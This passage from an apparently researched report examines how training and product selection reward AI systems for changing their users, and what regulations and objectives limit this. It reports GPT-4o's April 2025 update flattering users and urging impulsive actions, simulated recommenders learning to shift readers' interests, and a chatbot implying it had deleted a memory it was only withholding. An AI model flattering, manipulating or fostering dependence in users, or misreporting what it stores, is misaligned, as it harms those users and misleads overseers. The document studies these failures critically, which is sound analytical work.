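In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, influence incentives concern what the best-scoring policy does, so they can be present but hidden. Even a revealed incentive may go unpursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another strategy works better. Hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour, since readers may still change as a side effect. The practical danger is that developers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing which part of their training procedure hides it, and then change that part.

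### Two tests for a short-sighted learner

Krueger and colleagues devised two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and is trained to minimize its squared error. The intended prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next error, so it lowers the total expected error whenever that variance is more than 0.25. Ordinary training almost never produces this strategy, because each adjustment depends only on the current error, which pulls the prediction back towards zero.

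The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that the learner plays against its own previous move. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. A learner that always defects therefore averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. But the discount factor is zero, so the learner should still defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it means giving up reward now to create a better situation later. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender also made this trade when it showed people articles they rarely clicked.

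### What selection adds

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and periodically selects among them. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a program scores every learner after a fixed interval, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. PBT can find good settings, but it also copies the learners' weights, so it can select directly for behavior a learner has learned.

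Krueger and colleagues added PBT to both tests without changing the score or making the learners less myopic. Learners passed without PBT but often failed with PBT and a large population, predicting above 0.5 in the first test and cooperating in the second. The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and the failures generally also required short intervals between selections.

In the second test, for example, a few learners happen to cooperate for a while. By the end of the interval they score better than steady defectors because they benefit from their own earlier moves, and PBT copies them. This works because each learner has its own copy of the environment and so receives the benefits of what it did there. (Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among the copies.)

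PBT produced some cooperation even when it selected after every step, so a long interval is not the only possible cause. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation and a good score go together. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, under starting conditions that the researchers chose to favour the effect. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

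Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks something. Readers become more likely to return if the top article interests them, and seeing a topic at the top always increases their interest in it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. The researchers compared 20 separately trained recommenders with 20 under PBT, which selected the most accurate ones every ten steps.

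PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. Better accuracy alone might explain this, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Those under PBT had changed their readers more when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can benefit from a changed audience.

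This simulation shows that selecting on accuracy alone can increase a recommender's influence on its audience. The result depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on the mix changing faster than individual interests. The simulation provides little evidence about how real readers respond, because Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of change into it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

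A company that runs A/B tests selects between versions by hand, much as PBT selects between learners. Each version gets its own group of users, just as each learner gets its own environment. If a version makes its users more attached to the product, their extra visits count in that version's favour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company chose new versions of GPT-4o for ChatGPT. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch. For each update, engineers tested small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The combined candidate went through automated tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

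The April update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users and later called that the wrong decision.

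The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

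Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that engineers created many candidate versions and chose a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said the standout was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

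The claim that HH did better on daily return comes only from employees. OpenAI's own account of the A/B test mentions usage patterns but not daily return. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) does confirm that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness.

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also a problem. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also describe a series of updates in early 2025 that increased usage and made ChatGPT behave more like a friend. Flattery may therefore have built up over several releases, which would be harder to notice by comparing each version with the one before.

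Success with users also influenced how OpenAI trained later versions, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's (2025) Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. GPT-4o learned from comparisons between pairs of answers that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the model did so well with users that engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some staff. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this outer loop selected a training procedure as well as a model.

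OpenAI used users' reactions in two updates, the thumbs-based reward and the choice of HH, and the published accounts do not separate their effects. As with Meta's AI characters, the choice of HH would have closed the loop even if paid annotators had provided all the training rewards. But the higher return rate doesn't show that HH changed anyone's preferences, because people who already enjoyed praise would also have come back more often.

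### How strongly does product selection optimize?

Choosing between a few versions is weak optimization compared with training. Suppose candidates' effects on return visits follow a bell curve and the A/B test measures them perfectly. Picking the best of five then gains about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Real tests are noisy, so the actual gains are smaller. With about five major updates a year, ChatGPT's developers had few chances to accumulate such gains. By comparison, Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders went through a selection every ten steps.

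Selection is also limited to behaviour that some candidate already shows, so an A/B test can't find a version that makes people more dependent unless one is among the candidates. Training can supply new candidates. Rewarding thumbs-ups adjusts billions of weights towards whatever people like in a single reply, and an A/B test can then keep whichever resulting version also brings people back.

Selection has the advantage of a longer horizon than a reward for single replies. An A/B test that runs for several weeks and counts return visits credits a version for everything it did to its users in that time, without anyone having to work out which replies mattered. Carroll and colleagues advise treating the longest period covered by any metric as a recommender's real horizon. That advice should therefore apply to the release process as well as to training.

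A return-visit metric also can't distinguish usefulness from dependence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distress may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Either way, the metric would count these people as successes.

Human judgement is the other limit on selection, and PBT has no equivalent. People can reject the winner of an A/B test for reasons that no metric covers. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with HH, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. Public complaints then exposed the problem within two days because the flattery was obvious. A tester is much less likely to notice that a version gradually makes people rely on it, since each reply may look fine.

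Users can also put pressure on the developer directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, it faced a large user backlash, Platformer reported. Some users told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. If GPT-4o had made some of these users attached to its manner, its influence on them affected OpenAI's later choices without any A/B test. The complaints alone can't show this, because people may simply have liked GPT-4o better.

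### When software runs the outer loop

The limits on rounds, candidates and human attention are already weakening at YouTube. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe AI agents that redesign its recommenders. They state the task as

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

Here Φ is a configuration, including the model's architecture and reward function; θ*(Φ) is the set of weights that training with Φ produces; and M stands for the main business metrics in live use. The ranking model learns from the reward in Φ through reinforcement learning. The agents look for the Φ whose trained model does best on M, within limits on things such as training cost.

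One agent proposes changes every day and scores them on past data. A second agent ranks the candidates, moves the most promising into live experiments, and ends those that look unpromising. Both read a shared journal of earlier configurations and results. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when people did the work. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

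The agents can also rewrite the ranking model's reward. To do this, one of them queries user logs for signals that predict engagement, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. One new reward, which included a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site, raised the main metric by 0.05% across YouTube and by 0.17% on the page where YouTube tested it. In another case, an agent adjusted four reward settings using only live results. Within two weeks it found a combination that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

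The gains are small, but on average the agents' launches beat 64% of recent manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems and notes that agents that explore freely waste many trials, each of which takes substantial resources and gives noisy results. Even so, this setup is close to the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, with a horizon of days or weeks and control over what the inner model learns to maximize. If some available reward would raise the business metrics by making users more habitual, the agents could find it without anyone intending that. Wang and colleagues report changes in metrics, which do not show whether users' preferences changed.

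Software can select among finished models too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chooses which model answers each ChatGPT request, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Users' reactions would therefore affect which answers people got even if the weights of the answering models stayed fixed.

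### What OpenAI changed

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. Its first statement had also proposed giving long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback. As with clickbait, measuring satisfaction over a longer period could reduce flattery but also reward slower kinds of influence.

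OpenAI added a sycophancy score to the rewards used to train GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A developer can detect a harm in an A/B test if it measures that harm, as Meta did when it counted early goodbyes in its test of heart-trained models.

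Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a 3 October update that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI had prepared it with more than 170 mental-health experts. Commercial pressure was also growing. Four employees said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that training on such signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

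A growth target gives teams a reason to prefer versions that bring people back, the criterion that reportedly favoured HH, but it does not show how OpenAI chose any particular version. OpenAI's undated *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* also cites record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of the company's growth.

By September 2026, OpenAI had published tests for some of the relevant risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. It also states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could widely use it as a coding agent, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

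The emotional-reliance tests score the model's behaviour in difficult conversations, many of them based on real ones. They can catch a reply that tells a teenager to confide only in the chatbot, but detecting gradual dependence would require measuring users over time.

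## Which links can be cut, and what does each cut cost?

Developers can cut any of the four links, but each cut makes the product less useful. For example, an assistant without memory is less personal, and a model with frozen weights stops improving with use. Current laws mostly limit what a system observes about people and how it acts on them. Few rules cover the measured signal or the update. One complete cut opens the loop, but most cuts in practice are partial, and users' reactions can often re-enter through another part of the product.

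### Observing less

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, meets the requirement. Smaller platforms don't have to offer one (DLA Piper, 2025).

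The option to use a feed without profiling does little if people can't find it, or if the app keeps switching it off. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over both problems. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta must make the option easy to choose on Facebook and Instagram, and keep it on until the user changes it. According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the court considered the automatic return to the profiled feed a *dark pattern*, a design that undermines users' choices. Dutch users have had a lasting choice since 1 January 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. Meta appealed and lost in March 2026. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing and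 contested only procedural points.

Letting users turn off the profiled feed and saving that choice still leaves most of the loop in place. People who never change the setting stay in the profiled feed. Those who do change it keep the accounts they followed earlier, which is probably why switching off X's algorithm did not reverse its effect on political attitudes. The platform can also keep recording what they tap and train its other rankers on that data.

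At the time of the ruling, people on the chronological feed had to return to the profiled one to reach their direct messages, according to DLA Piper. The court did not decide whether this avoidable inconvenience was also a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom had not requested an order about it. Any chronological feed will also be unable to find posts from strangers that a particular reader would like.

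For chatbots, the equivalent cut is to remove memory between conversations. California will require this by default for many minors under SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law applies to companion chatbots, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Operators will have to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for users under 18, and only a parent will be able to turn it on. However, operators can provide memory by default to users aged 16 and 17 if they have effective safeguards, such as controls that prevent it from reinforcing earlier conversations about risky subjects.

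The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to identify users, keep them safe or "enable user preferences". The last exception could allow a closed loop, because the PAHF agent described earlier records what users want and revises its notes when they correct it. A note that a teenager prefers encouraging feedback might count as a preference under this exception, even if the chatbot wrote it after seeing which replies the teenager responded well to, though regulators or courts would have to decide.

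Turning memory off doesn't delete the conversations. A draft of California's SB 1119, described in a State Assembly analysis, defined an "ephemeral mode" in which the operator permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. This would have limited later training as well as memory, but the enacted law contains no such mode.

How much users lose when memory is removed depends on the task. In the PAHF experiments with simulated users, memory and feedback more than doubled the share of household tasks that the agent completed correctly. But when real people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, they did not prefer the ones that used memory. OpenAI supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom, partly because the bill preserved "responsible uses of memory" for educational and safety features.

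Removing memory prevents an assistant from learning about one person over months, but a shared model can still learn about types of people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to recognise gameable users from their first message, without any notes about them.

A less drastic option is to let users see and edit the memory. Someone who keeps an agent's notes in a file on their own computer can delete a line and know that the agent won't read it again. Many assistants keep the notes on the company's servers, where deletion is harder to confirm. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, tested the memory controls of several products with her team. Her essay *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* reports that deletion sometimes worked, but that sometimes a system implied it had removed a memory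 and said only when questioned further that it was just not mentioning it. A chatbot's account of its own memory is weak evidence, and one reader could not reproduce the result with ChatGPT. Users may also have to delete the original conversation, since the system could extract the same fact from it again.

Notes stored on a user's own computer still reach the company whenever the assistant sends them to a model on the company's servers. User-held memory therefore lets people control what the assistant reads about them, but not necessarily what the company learns.

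### Limiting what the system does

An assistant that only replies has fewer chances to influence people than one that can start conversations. An analysis for the California Legislature describes companion bots that send unprompted messages to inactive users, telling them they are missed. Operators can easily optimize these messages by sending several versions and counting who comes back. SB 1119 will turn off push notifications for minors by default. Minors lose little from this in companionship apps, but it also blocks reminders they would have welcomed, such as one to revise for an exam.

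The law will also limit minors to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day by default. If a developer scores a chatbot on minutes of use, the daily limit weakens the loop because persuading someone to stay for a third hour no longer raises the score. But a teenager who uses the chatbot for 20 minutes a day could still use it for another 100, so the incentive to lengthen ordinary use remains. The limits protect the heaviest users most, but they can also interrupt a pupil in the middle of a long piece of homework.

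California's existing rule, SB 243, is weaker. Since 1 January 2026, it has required chatbots to remind users at least every three hours to take a break if the operator knows they are minors, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. SB 1119 deletes this requirement without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so apparently neither the old reminders nor the new limits will apply in the first half of 2027.

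Other parts of SB 1119 will require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. These rules cover several behaviours that a model might learn by itself because they increase use. But they have the same weakness as the filters that Williams and colleagues tested, because forbidding some behaviours doesn't remove the reward for finding others.

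Newsom also signed AB 1709, which requires social media platforms either to stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, or to exclude those users. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged a veto, arguing that the definition is so broad that the law would effectively ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information.

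China's rules on companion services have already led companies to withdraw features. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Providers must not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependency, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must display a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This rule on leaving removes a simple way to increase the time people spend on the service, and users lose almost nothing as a result.

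ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off custom agents in their apps Doubao and Qwen. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), people had used these features to build tutors and assistants as well as companions. Qwen users were to lose their agents' settings and past conversations, while Doubao planned to keep the data available until 15 October. Users protested the loss of their chat histories. The rules exclude education services and work assistants, so the companies apparently found it easier to remove the whole feature than to separate the permitted uses. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that a third app, Yuanbao, also suspended its agents.

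The EU's AI Act restricts AI systems' actions according to their effects. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded people to stop taking necessary medicine could meet this test. A feed that gradually led people to open an app slightly more often probably would not, because the harm to each person is small. The test also depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which is hard to determine for a product people use every day.

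For agents with tools, developers can limit what the agent is allowed to change. A calendar agent might read appointments but need the user's approval to move or decline one. This prevents it from changing the user's schedule without their knowledge, but approving every step takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. People may also start to approve everything without reading it. Each approval or rejection also gives the developer new data on which kinds of proposal the user accepts. An agent trained on this data could learn to word its requests more persuasively, so a limit on actions can strengthen the measure link.

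### Changing what counts as success

A developer can keep return visits and time spent out of the training reward while still recording them for other purposes, such as planning server capacity. Training then can't directly reward a reply because the user came back. But a reward that contains no usage data can still favour engagement if it includes something correlated with coming back. The hearts in Meta's experiment were associated with higher retention among new users, and the annotators for Meta's AI characters ranked replies by how engaging they found them.

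California considered regulating this link but dropped the idea. An early draft of SB 243, published by LegiPlex, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", or from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The clause was still in the bill when a California State Assembly committee analysed it in July 2025, but it is not in the enacted law. The draft that defined an ephemeral mode also defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. SB 1119 instead prohibits disproportionate flattery, whatever the reason. That standard is easier to judge from a transcript, but it leaves the company free to choose the training signal that produces the flattery.

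AI companies have made promises about the measured signal. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. In January 2026, when it announced plans for ads in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence answers and repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. Anthropic promised the following month to keep Claude free of ads. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still optimize for whether users return each day, a measure it also tracks and which reportedly favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. Someone who opens the app for two minutes every morning counts fully as a daily user but adds little to time spent.

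Advertising gives the company another reason to change what users want. SB 1119 will prohibit operators from using personal information from children's chats to target ads at them. Operators can still show ads that match an interest in goods or services that the child expressed in the same session, but they can't use that information to build a profile. The law therefore prevents a long-term loop between chats and ads.

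Some rules limit how people's data can be used, rather than which score a model can be optimized for. In China, companion services need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. SB 1119 allows operators to use children's information only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested. Training a model to answer questions better might count as maintaining the service, so it is unclear how much training on children's reactions SB 1119 prevents.

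The developer can also hire annotators to score the replies, which removes the reward for making users more dependent. But annotators are imperfect substitutes for users, as Meta found with its AI characters, and unlike a user who followed the advice, they can't tell whether it worked.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a way to keep users in the loop without letting a system profit from changing them. It trains several learners at once and keeps moving them, so that each one leaves before it can benefit from its influence. Number N learners and N separate user groups from 0 to N − 1. The procedure repeats the following steps:

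1. At step t, assign learner i to group (i + t) mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N.
2. Each learner observes its group, acts and receives a reward.
3. The groups stay as the learners left them, and every learner moves to the next group.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the outer loop compares the learners' scores, copies the best and replaces the worst.

With three learners, A, B and C, the rotation looks like this.

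| Step | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C |
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose A makes group 0 more habitual at step 0. A loses one point immediately, but the group yields three extra points at step 1. The outer loop selects after these two steps. The learners' totals, relative to what they would have scored if nobody had influenced anyone, are as follows.

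| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners stay with their groups | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learners rotate | −1 | 0 | +3 |

Without rotation, the outer loop copies A and spreads its habit-forming behaviour. With rotation, C gets the benefit of A's influence, and A is the learner most likely to be replaced. If all three learners influence their groups, they all gain equally.

The number of learners should exceed the number of steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a group before its score counts. In the example, A would return to group 0 at step 3. The method also assumes that the groups don't affect each other, but real users affect each other when they talk or share posts.

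In Krueger and colleagues' two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was in the prisoner's dilemma, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and selection followed every step. Swapping also worked on the short-sighted Q-learning that had sometimes failed without any outer loop, and none of those learners ended up mostly cooperating.

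Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. With selection, it did not significantly change how quickly or how far the readers shifted. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the groups of readers grow apart, and a recommender that has adapted to one group may make the wrong recommendations for the next.

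That explains the poorer learning better than it explains why readers kept shifting. The experiment had 20 learners and selected every ten steps, which was enough for the rotation to work as intended. The simulation made readers more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top, so part of the shift would have happened under any recommender. But that effect doesn't explain the extra shift that selection caused, so the failure remains partly unexplained.

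A company could try something similar in an A/B test by moving users between versions every week. If version A made people return more often out of habit, some of those visits would be counted toward version B. But the rotation would also hide slow benefits. If one version of a tutoring model gave pupils a firm grasp of fractions in a week, their later progress would be credited to the other version. Users would also have to put up with an assistant whose manner kept changing.

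### Slowing or stopping the update

Freezing the weights after release prevents a model from learning from its users' reactions. This is a major loss for products that improve through feedback. Part of CodeBuddy's higher acceptance rate, for example, came from training on users' finished code. A frozen model also becomes outdated as programming tools, news and users' needs change.

Retraining in batches keeps most of these benefits and gives the developer time to test each version. The loss in accuracy can be small, as ByteDance's researchers found when they compared updates every five hours with updates every half hour on public ad-click data. The loss is probably larger for breaking news or new videos, because a model can't recommend them well until it has information about them.

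Slower retraining doesn't change what training rewards. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, so a company that ran comparable rounds once a month could reach the same result within a few months. The delay helps only if someone uses it to look for effects on users and can stop the release.

SB 1119 will require some of this work. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator will have to assess the risks to children, document the assessment and take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it performs. If a model changes slightly every few hours, no single update might qualify, although the changes could add up to a different product within weeks. ChatGPT's flattery may also have built up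 this way in early 2025.

Under China's rules, providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds would make some companies reassess a chatbot after its audience had grown, even if the software were the same. But each threshold applies only once, and an assessment at launch can't measure what months of use will do to people.

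### Ways around a single cut

Freezing a model's weights prevents much less adaptation than it appears to. In OpenClaw-RL's experiments with simulated users, an agent with frozen weights and a memory system adapted to a user about as quickly as one whose weights were trained on that user's replies.

Lessons stored in one user's memory can also spread to other users without any change in the weights. Suppose the memory notes for thousands of users show that people stay longer when the assistant mentions their earlier worries. If a developer, or a program that summarises the notes, adds this tactic to the shared system prompt, the assistant will use it with everyone from the next conversation on. Such a change can reach users quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt overnight to reduce flattery.

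Other cuts have similar gaps.

| Cut | A way around it | What else would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | The user still follows accounts that the profiled feed introduced | The list of followed accounts |
| No memory between conversations | A shared model recognises types of user from their first message | Training on pooled feedback |
| No notifications | The assistant ends conversations with a reason to come back tomorrow | The reward for return visits, or the rules on what it can say |
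| No usage data in the training reward | The developer ships the version with the most return visits | The criteria for choosing a release |
| Frozen weights | Feedback revises the notes, or trains a router that chooses between models | The memory rules and the router's training |

A developer can find the update links by tracing everything that the measured signal can change. If thumbs-ups reach the training team, the memory system and the people who approve releases, the product has three possible update links, and cutting one leaves two. Tracing them takes little effort compared with retraining a model, but someone needs access to all three parts of the company.

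### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the cuts that users can see. Anyone with a Dutch Instagram account can choose the chronological feed, close the app and check which feed appears the next day. A parent will be able to see whether a chatbot stops after an hour. Researchers can test memory deletion by telling an assistant a fact, deleting it and asking about it later, although an assistant that doesn't mention the fact may still have it stored.

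Checking the measured signal or the update requires access to the company's records. Bogen expects this to be harder for chatbots than it has been for social media, because people talk to chatbots privately and the answers vary. Researchers have already had trouble studying social media. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying how personalized advertising spread misinformation. It cited users' privacy, but the researchers and regulators disputed that argument.

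SB 1119 gives independent auditors access to the documents they reasonably need. The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 1 January 2029, and operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The operator sends a summary to the state's attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. According to the bill's history at CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on the audits from 2028.

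China's companion rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so a violation affecting 100,000 children could in principle cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even a thorough audit under SB 1119 could miss an optimization loop. The auditor must assess the operator's safety policies, its measures against the risks it found, and its compliance with the rules on default settings and data. The report does not have to include the model's training reward or the metrics the operator used to choose between versions. An operator could pass with memory off, notifications off and a one-hour limit, and still ship whichever version brought the most teenagers back the next day.

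## Can the objective be changed so that influence does not pay?

Developers can change the objective so that training gives a system little or no credit for changing its users. In simulations, such objectives have reduced influence, though rarely to zero, and have often lowered performance. None of the experiments involved real users. The hardest part is deciding which changes in a person are acceptable, which can't be done with mathematics alone.

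### Leaving out reward that comes through the user

Rewarding a news feed for giving its readers good political views would require the designer to decide which views are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to influence such things at all. It defines *delicate state* as the parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and where deliberate action can easily do harm. The rest is *robust state*, such as the bandwidth that a recommended video uses.

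In ordinary training, a recommendation can raise the reward by two routes. The reader may click on it, or it may change the reader's interests and so bring more clicks later. A *path-specific objective* leaves out the second route. Training calculates the later clicks as if the reader's interests had developed under some default action, so the system picks the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z_default)

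where U is the total reward and Z_default is the delicate state that would have followed the default action. Ordinary training uses the delicate state that follows a itself.

In the earlier example based on Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, starting with seven right-wing items raised a left-wing user's expected total from 12 clicks to about 18. If the calculation holds the user's chance of clicking left-wing items at the initial 40%, the remaining 23 left-wing items add only about 9 clicks, for a total of about 10. That is below the original 12, so polarizing the user no longer raises the expected total.

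Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, game ends | 1 point, game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, game ends |
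| Barge | Person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way for 10 points. In training, the path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

The agent isn't trying to keep the person dry, though, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way and collects the 10 points. The researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, and it sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage. They consider this useful because the agent still adapts to changes it had no reason to cause, but it is less attractive in a feed. Suppose a feed accidentally got Bob, the user in the earlier example, interested in conspiracy theories. If its designers measured his interests again before each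 recommendation, the feed would have good reason to keep showing him those theories.

The method also requires causal knowledge that platforms mostly lack, namely how a user would have changed under the default action. Nobody can observe this for a user who received a different action. Randomized experiments can identify the effect over a single step, but in general not over several. A reader's first click, for instance, affects both what the feed shows next and what the reader becomes interested in, and separating the two effects takes a simulator or extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations: simulating the user under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how such preferences usually drift, or holding the preferences fixed.

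They tested all three versions in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where selecting the most accurate recommenders made readers' interests change faster. The new selection score measured how well each recommender would have done if readers' interests had followed the baseline. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in readers' interests without meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced the change at first but increased it later.

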